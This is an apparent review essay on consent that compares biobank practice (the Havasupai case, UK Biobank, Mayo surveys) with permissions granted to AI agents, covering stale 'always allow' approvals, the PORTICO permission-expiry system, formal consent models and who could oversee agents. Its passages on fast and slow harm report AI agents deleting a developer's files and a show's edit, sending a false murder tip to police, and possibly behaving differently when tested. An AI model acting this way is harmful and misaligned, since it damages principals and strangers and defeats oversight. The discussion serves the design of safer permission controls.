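In 1989, members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University why diabetes was increasing in their community. *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* describes what followed. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers collected blood from about 400 members, who signed a form allowing the researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The members believed the research would be about diabetes. The researchers didn't find the genetic link they were looking for, but kept using the samples to study migration, mental health and alcoholism without telling the tribe. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this at a dissertation presentation in 2003.

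The review *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the tribe sued in 2004 and settled in April 2010. It received financial compensation and got the samples back. Members said they would not have agreed to research on schizophrenia, because mental illness carried a heavy stigma in the community.

Accounts disagree about the consent. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* counts roughly 100 people in 1990 and 130 afterwards, and says the researchers did not seek written informed consent. It also says the tribal council had authorized only the diabetes research, which the researchers dropped in 1991 without telling the tribe the outcome.

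Part of the gap in this case may have existed from the start, although people often cite the case as an example of research drifting from its original purpose. The university's ethics board had approved studies of schizophrenia as well as diabetes, and "behavioral/medical disorders" can plausibly include both. For the schizophrenia studies, the main failure was that members didn't know what the form allowed. The migration studies are a clearer example of a new use, since migration is not a disorder.

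Asking people before each new study would have dealt with both problems, and so would a permission that ended with the diabetes research. A right to withdraw did almost nothing for people who believed the diabetes research was the only project.

UK Biobank faced a much milder version of the problem. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited half a million people, who agreed to let it follow their medical records. Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) explain in *The research relationship* that some of these records come with stored tissue, such as a biopsy in a hospital laboratory. About 15 years after people joined, UK Biobank wanted to know whether their consent covered that tissue.

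The Human Tissue Authority, the regulator, thought that new consent might be necessary. Its test was whether participants would be surprised. The form didn't mention tissue in medical records, and in UK Biobank's survey about half of the respondents hadn't realized that records could include it. But the survey hadn't asked whether they would mind, and people can be surprised by something they are happy to allow.

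Thompson and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 participants. Many hadn't known about the tissue or had forgotten agreeing to share their records, but they didn't want UK Biobank to ask again. They saw their original consent as the start of a relationship in which UK Biobank would make the ethical decisions. They worried that repeated requests would waste money, turn consent into a box-ticking exercise and lead people to leave the study.

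The participants in these groups were probably among UK Biobank's keenest supporters. Ninety of the 94 were white, none lived in a highly deprived area, and a UK Biobank employee attended every session. People who distrusted the organization might have stayed away or kept quiet. The participants' trust also rested on years of newsletters, ethics committees and no scandal that they knew of, a history that a new assistant from an unfamiliar company lacks.

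### Which new uses people want to hear about

In *Managing the unimaginable*, Sutton, Pacyna and colleagues (2019) surveyed 687 American participants in the Mayo Clinic Biobank about whole genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA. More than 96% would allow it on their sample, but 61% wanted the biobank to contact them first. They were divided on whether sequencing could go ahead if the biobank couldn't reach them.

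The British and American findings are easier to reconcile if people care whether a use feels new. The UK Biobank participants thought they had already handed over everything in their medical records, so they saw the tissue as part of the original agreement. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found the same reasoning about boundaries in Scotland. Whole-genome sequencing, by contrast, may have felt like a new kind of research. People can also have mixed feelings about being asked. Among the Toronto leukemia patients, 58% called a request before each study a waste of time and money, yet 52% said it would make them feel respected and involved.

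*Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers* surveyed volunteers and found that they cared more about who used their DNA than about which disease it was used to study. The table shows how many would let a further study use it without contacting them again.

| | Same disease | Different disease |
|---|---|---|
| Same researcher | 58% | 44% |
| Different researcher | 31% | 26% |

The share fell by 27 points when only the researcher changed and by 14 points when only the disease changed. If principals feel similarly, an assistant should ask before it starts sending their calendar to another company, even if it is still only booking hotels.

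Wallace and colleagues give figures for how often people agree when researchers do ask about a new use:

- ACT, the American study that needed permission to put data in a federal genetics database, asked 1,340 people. Of these, 86% agreed and 11% declined.
- MONICA, the heart disease study, asked 1,409 people about genetic research on their stored blood. Academic research got a yes from 93%, and commercial research from 91%.
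- HUNT 2, a Norwegian health study, contacted 61,426 people when it added a genetic component, and 1.9% withdrew.

The difference between 11% and 1.9% may exist partly because declining one new use is a smaller step than withdrawing consent. Although most people agreed, ACT would have put the data of 152 people who objected into the database if it hadn't asked. Whether avoiding that is worth contacting 1,340 people depends on how much the new use could hurt the few who object. That possible harm varies far more across most agents' actions than across studies of stored blood.

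### How approvals pile up

An agent's uses can change without anyone proposing a new use. Suppose the travel assistant asks in March to save itineraries in a shared folder, in April to email a conference mailing list, and in June to use an add-on that fills in expense forms. Each time, the principal chooses "always allow" to get the task done. All three approvals are still in effect in October, after the tasks are over.

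Approvals can accumulate quickly. If the principal stores one a week and needs each for two weeks, after a year the assistant holds 52 approvals, of which the principal still needs two. Deleting each approval after 30 days without use would reduce the total to about six.

The things a permission covers can change too. A colleague may give an outside company access to the shared folder, journalists may join the mailing list, or the add-on may update itself and start sending data elsewhere. The stored rule still matches the action because the folder, the list and the add-on have kept their names, but saving a file to the folder now means giving it to another company. To catch this, the principal would have to notice the change and remember the approval, because the software has stored that approval and won't ask again.

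Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that stored approvals can let an agent take harmful actions later without asking again. Narrower approvals reduce this risk but don't remove it, since even permission to write to a single folder can outlast the reason it was given.

### Ending a permission with the step that needed it

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Lingering Authority* that even permission for one task often lasts too long. An agent may need a file for only one step, yet keep access to it until the whole task ends. Santos-Grueiro proposes PORTICO, a system that ends each temporary permission when the step that justified it is finished.

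PORTICO is software that sits between a coding agent's language model and its tools. It works from a written contract that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, and which events end each later permission. In the main example, the agent has to add a time limit to one part of a program and carry it through to a second file:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test, and the command that runs the test.
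2. It tries to read an unrelated note about packaging. Nothing in the contract allows this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues temporary keys, called handles, for reading and editing that file.
4. The agent makes its edits and the tests pass. PORTICO treats this as the end of the step and cancels the handles.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

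Write V_t for the set of powers the agent can use at turn t, α for one temporary power, and c for the first turn after the step has closed. The rule is then

α ∉ V_t for every t ≥ c

The agent can regain access to the same file only through a new grant. An outside event, such as a new phase of the task or a person's approval, must justify that grant. The agent's own explanation of why it needs the file isn't enough.

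Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never canceled them. Both completed the tasks equally well. When the agent tried ten times to reuse old permissions after the steps had closed, PORTICO blocked every attempt and the other version allowed every one. In a separate check, PORTICO blocked all six late edits to files, and the other version allowed them all. These tests don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work.

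The options the agent could see also affected what it proposed. In another comparison, the rules for carrying out actions stayed the same, but one version let the agent propose a much wider range of actions. Neither version carried out a forbidden action, but the wider range led to 84 blocked proposals, up from 67. Hiding an old permission from the agent may therefore prevent some wasted attempts as well as harm.

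Short permissions like these don't require asking the principal more questions. PORTICO can approve the request for the second file by itself, because the contract already covers it. For the Vienna trip, a contract might let the assistant charge the card after it finds a hotel within budget, and end that power when the hotel confirms the booking. The principal would approve the contract once, and the assistant would hold the power to pay for only a few minutes.

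However, PORTICO can only be as good as the contract, which someone has to write. Like Zhang and Zhang's monitor, it also needs access to every action and accurate information about what each one does. If the mailing list in the contract gains new members, PORTICO will still treat an email to the list as the same action.

As with queued bookings, canceling a permission may come too late to stop a payment already on its way to the hotel. Zhu and Wang note that the system must either let the payment finish before closing the step or check the permission again when the payment takes effect. PORTICO's tests avoided the problem by handling one request at a time, which a busy assistant dealing with several companies can't always do.

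## How far biobank findings apply to AI agents

A biobank and an AI travel assistant both rely on an agreement about future uses that nobody can list in advance. The person who agreed is usually absent when each use comes up, so someone must either ask them again or rely on rules. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), which is about AI systems' use of people's data, lists the assumptions behind ordinary consent: a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable responsible parties, a time limit and a working way to withdraw. All five are hard to supply for a biobank or an agent.

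The resemblance between biobanks and AI agents isn't enough reason to copy the biobanks' approach to consent. Mikkelsen and colleagues reject study-specific consent for biobanks partly because it developed in clinical research, where the clearest risks were usually physical. If a consent procedure has to fit the risks, one that suits biobanks may suit agents badly, because an agent can spend money and delete files.

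### How the two cases differ

Biobanks ask donors for consent far less often than AI agents ask users for permission. Some of Yan's participants answered 18 requests in one simulated day, which would take a donor 18 years at one request a year. This difference in frequency favors fewer questions for agents, and so longer permissions for routine work. It also makes a badly drawn rule more harmful, because an agent may apply it fifty times before anyone looks at the results. The rules that replace the questions therefore need to be narrower than a biobank's.

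A committee usually reviews research projects before they begin, whereas many agent actions go ahead without outside review. Wiertz and Boldt argue that consent can be less specific where data protection is strong, institutions are accountable and the public has good reason to trust them. Specific consent matters more where those safeguards are weak, as they currently are for most agents. This favors narrower and shorter permissions than biobanks use.

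A stored blood sample changes little, even as the science around it advances, but an AI agent can get a new tool, memory or model while an authorization is in force. This favors asking the person again when something relevant changes. The companies the agent deals with can change too. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent between agents, points out that an agent commits the person it acts for to the terms of the services it uses. Under a US model law on electronic transactions, such a contract can bind that person even if they don't know about it. If a hotel-booking site changes its terms and the agent keeps acting on the old ones, the person's legal exposure grows even though the agent hasn't changed.

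Biobank donors mostly give for other people's benefit. Wiertz and Boldt think the strongest argument for broad consent is probably that medical progress is a public good and constant requests for consent would slow it. A principal who wants a hotel room has no comparable duty to let the agent act without asking again. But the principal also benefits from not being interrupted, so broad permission can be sensible if the principal understands what they are permitting.

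The principal can also see much of what results from an agent's actions. A wrong hotel shows up in the confirmation email, while a biobank donor may never learn which studies used their blood. Longer permissions are therefore safer for actions whose results the principal can see and still undo than for reading and sharing data. Jenkins and colleagues warn that someone who delegates a task may see little of the intermediate steps, including which data the agent used. An agent can also infer things nobody told it. If it suggests going for a run and the principal declines, it may have learned something about the principal's health.

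### Fast harm, slow harm and other people

An agent may do its worst damage in less time than it takes to read a permission request. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at about 466 files a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. These are press reports of single incidents, so they don't show how often such things happen. But no expiry date would have prevented damage this fast, so the authorization has to limit what the agent can do or require a person to approve the action first.

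Harm can also build up from steps that each look reasonable. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, imagine a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests, who is traveling when a test is due. An agent following an approved protocol reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Closing the task may remove the only reminder about the new test, and a clinician who approved the four steps one by one could easily miss that risk.

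Liu and Liu distinguish between undoing an action and still being able to correct the situation. They propose that separate software restrict the agent's permissions when the time left for correction falls below a preset margin, and keep them restricted until a clinician renews them. They recommend asking patients to renew permission in proportion to material changes, not for every routine adjustment. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that it could lead to too many alarms and habitual approval. Still, it ties renewal to the shrinking time left to correct a mistake, a reason that rarely applies to biobanks.

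A study can harm a donor's relatives or community, as the Havasupai case showed, but an agent can act on strangers directly. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police. A principal can't consent for the police or for anyone a false tip might implicate. Changing how long an authorization lasts doesn't solve this problem, so agents need rules that the principal can't waive.

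Other people may also rely on a permission after it has ended, under the rule on apparent authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he still owed a trader who hadn't heard about the insanity. An AI agent may deal with hundreds of such traders in an afternoon, so the paper proposes sending each revocation directly to software at every company involved, and the software would then refuse the agent.

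### Which findings carry over

There seems to be no study comparing the same people's choices about a biobank and an AI agent, so the following are judgements based on these differences.

| Biobank finding | Does it apply to agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People forget what they agreed to | Probably | Both involve one agreement followed by activity that is mostly out of sight |
| People rarely revise their choices | Probably | Revising takes effort, and usually nothing prompts it |
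| People skip optional settings pages | Probably | Both kinds of settings get in the way of something the person came to do |
| Many people want a request for every new use | Probably not | They were picturing occasional research projects, not dozens of actions a day |
| Most people agree to a new use when asked | Probably not | Another study costs a donor little, but another action can cost a principal a lot |
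| People accept broad consent | Only with similar oversight | Donors were also accepting the institutions that decide how to use their samples |

People will probably forget some permissions more than others, because they see only some of what an assistant does. The recall figures from biobanks are therefore a better guide to permissions used in the background, such as data sharing, than to permissions for actions people see, such as bookings.

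Principals, like biobank donors, will probably tend to leave their choices unchanged, but they will surely revise them more often than the CHRIS participants did, if only because a bad booking costs them money. A permission that causes no visible trouble could easily go unrevised for years, as most donors' choices do.

The riskiest step in applying biobank findings to AI agents is assuming that people who accept broad consent for research would also accept it for agents. In Sweden, most participants were happy for ethics committees to decide for them, and UK Biobank's volunteers trusted an organization with a long record. A company that cites these results to justify an "always allow" button is relying on trust that other institutions earned. The results couldn't support such a button unless something decided which new uses of the permission to allow, as ethics committees do for new studies.

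### What could take the ethics committee's place

An ethics committee can read a whole research proposal and refuse it before the work starts, but it is too slow to review each hotel booking an AI agent makes. Jenkins and colleagues say any human overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems and putting them right. Each possible substitute for the committee lacks at least one of these.

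An employer's policy can work quickly if software enforces it, and an employer can usually see what an agent does in the company's own systems. But the employer isn't independent, because it wants the work done. Someone booking a family holiday also has no employer policy to rely on. Cross cites an IBM study in which only 37% of executives said their governance frameworks were designed to scale with the use of agents. Liu and Liu stress that a clinician's approval can't replace the patient's. Similarly, an employer's approval, even under a good policy, doesn't settle whether an employee accepts an assistant reading their personal messages.

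Outside auditors come closest to being as independent as a committee, though that depends on who chooses and pays them. They can examine tests, records and the design of the permission system, but usually only from time to time. Jenkins and colleagues consider one-time certification insufficient because an agent may change after the audit or behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Outside testing also seems to be rare, or at least rarely published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The index's website reports that 23 of them had no information about third-party testing and that 25 had no disclosed internal safety results. Some makers may have tested their agents without saying so, and newer products may do better, but a principal can't rely on unpublished audits.

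The websites and services where an agent acts can also set rules. An airline sees every request it receives and can refuse one immediately. But it doesn't see the principal's instructions or the other bookings for the trip, so it can't tell whether the hotel is in the wrong city. It might also block an outside assistant to keep customers looking at its own offers.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes limiting this power. People who may use a service would generally be free to send an authenticated agent instead, with a strong presumption against blocking it. The agent would still do wrong if it went beyond its task, for instance by collecting training data for its maker. This division of rights is reasonable, but it only lets the platform control access to its own site and doesn't make it responsible for protecting the principal's wishes.

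A second model can review every action within seconds if the agent cannot bypass it, but it may not be independent of the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A reviewer from the same family as the agent may misread an instruction in the same way. Liu and Liu warn that even a separate supervisor can fail in the same ways as the system it monitors. They would prevent the agent from changing its own permissions or the evidence used to check it, use fixed rules for clear-cut checks such as deadlines, and send ambiguous cases to a clinician.

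Sending doubtful cases to a person doesn't guarantee a good decision either, as the model-review group in Yan's experiment showed.

The closest substitute for a biobank's review committee is probably a panel with no stake in the product, supported by software and auditors. The panel could decide which kinds of action require asking the person again, and the software could quickly apply those decisions to each booking without waiting for the panel to deliberate. Auditors could then check samples of the results, including actions the software allowed without asking anyone. Someone would still have to fund the panel and give it the power to stop a product. Research law and institutional rules provide this for biobanks.

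### Consent theory for software agents

Some computer scientists have started from theories of consent instead of biobanks. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on communication to set out conditions for valid consent. The person must act freely and on true beliefs, be mentally capable, intend to consent and pay adequate attention. The other party must not mislead them or hold power over them, and the consent must comply with the law.

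By this standard, a principal who clicks "allow" without reading hasn't given valid consent, and neither has one who wrongly believes the assistant reads only travel emails. Singh accepts that software can't observe some of these conditions directly and would need extensive dialogue with the user to assess them. That is a problem, because checking whether people are paying attention would mean asking them even more questions.

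Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, turn consent into a record that software can check. It has five parts:

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

G gives consent and R receives it. N is the set of norms they agree on, g is the goal that R states, and t is the action that needs consent. For a hotel payment, G is the principal, R is the assistant, g is to book a room in Vienna, and t is charging the card.

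When R asks for consent, N must include an authorization and a commitment. The authorization applies only while a condition c holds:

c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp

c_det is the condition that activates the authorization, c_exp is the condition that ends it, and ¬ means "not". The principal could set c_det to "the organizers have confirmed the dates" and c_exp to "the conference is cancelled". The assistant may then pay only after the dates are confirmed and while the conference hasn't been cancelled. In return, the commitment requires the assistant to get the room if it charges the card. The "always allow" menus in coding agents record what the agent may do, but not what it has promised to achieve.

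A consent begins in negotiation and becomes active if the two sides agree, or "deferred" if they don't. An active consent can end in four ways:

- Honoured: the parties have kept every norm and R has achieved the goal.
- Violated: someone has broken a norm.
- Unrealised: the authorization expired before R used it.
- Renegotiate: one side withdrew.

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which allegedly stored biometric data from users' photos without consent. In their version, the user allows Facebook to scan a photo to suggest a tag. Nothing in the agreement lifts the ban on storing biometric data, so the ban still applies. Similarly, permission to read an inbox to find an itinerary wouldn't let the assistant build a profile of the principal's friends.

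Under the model, a change to the agent, action, goal or norms creates a new consent, but the passage of time doesn't end an old one. For example, if a parent lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep, the consent still holds although the parent is no longer thinking about it. Wiertz and Boldt report a concern among some biobank ethicists that, over long periods, broad consent may lose its validity if participants have forgotten about it, even though nobody has withdrawn. A developer who shares that concern could set the model's c_exp to "90 days have passed since the principal last confirmed".

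Standing permission fits the consent model less well. A consent is honoured, and ends, when the assistant reaches its goal, but "handle my travel" has no final goal, so the software would probably need a new record for each trip. The consent model also represents the assistant by a single symbol, R, and has no test for whether an assistant with a new underlying AI model is still R. Zhang and Zhang's list of permitted changes could provide one.

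Apeiron and colleagues haven't yet built their model into a working system or tested it with users, so it is unclear whether people would state their goals and end conditions precisely enough for software to enforce them. Many of Yan's participants, who had only four rules to set, chose "ask" for every one.
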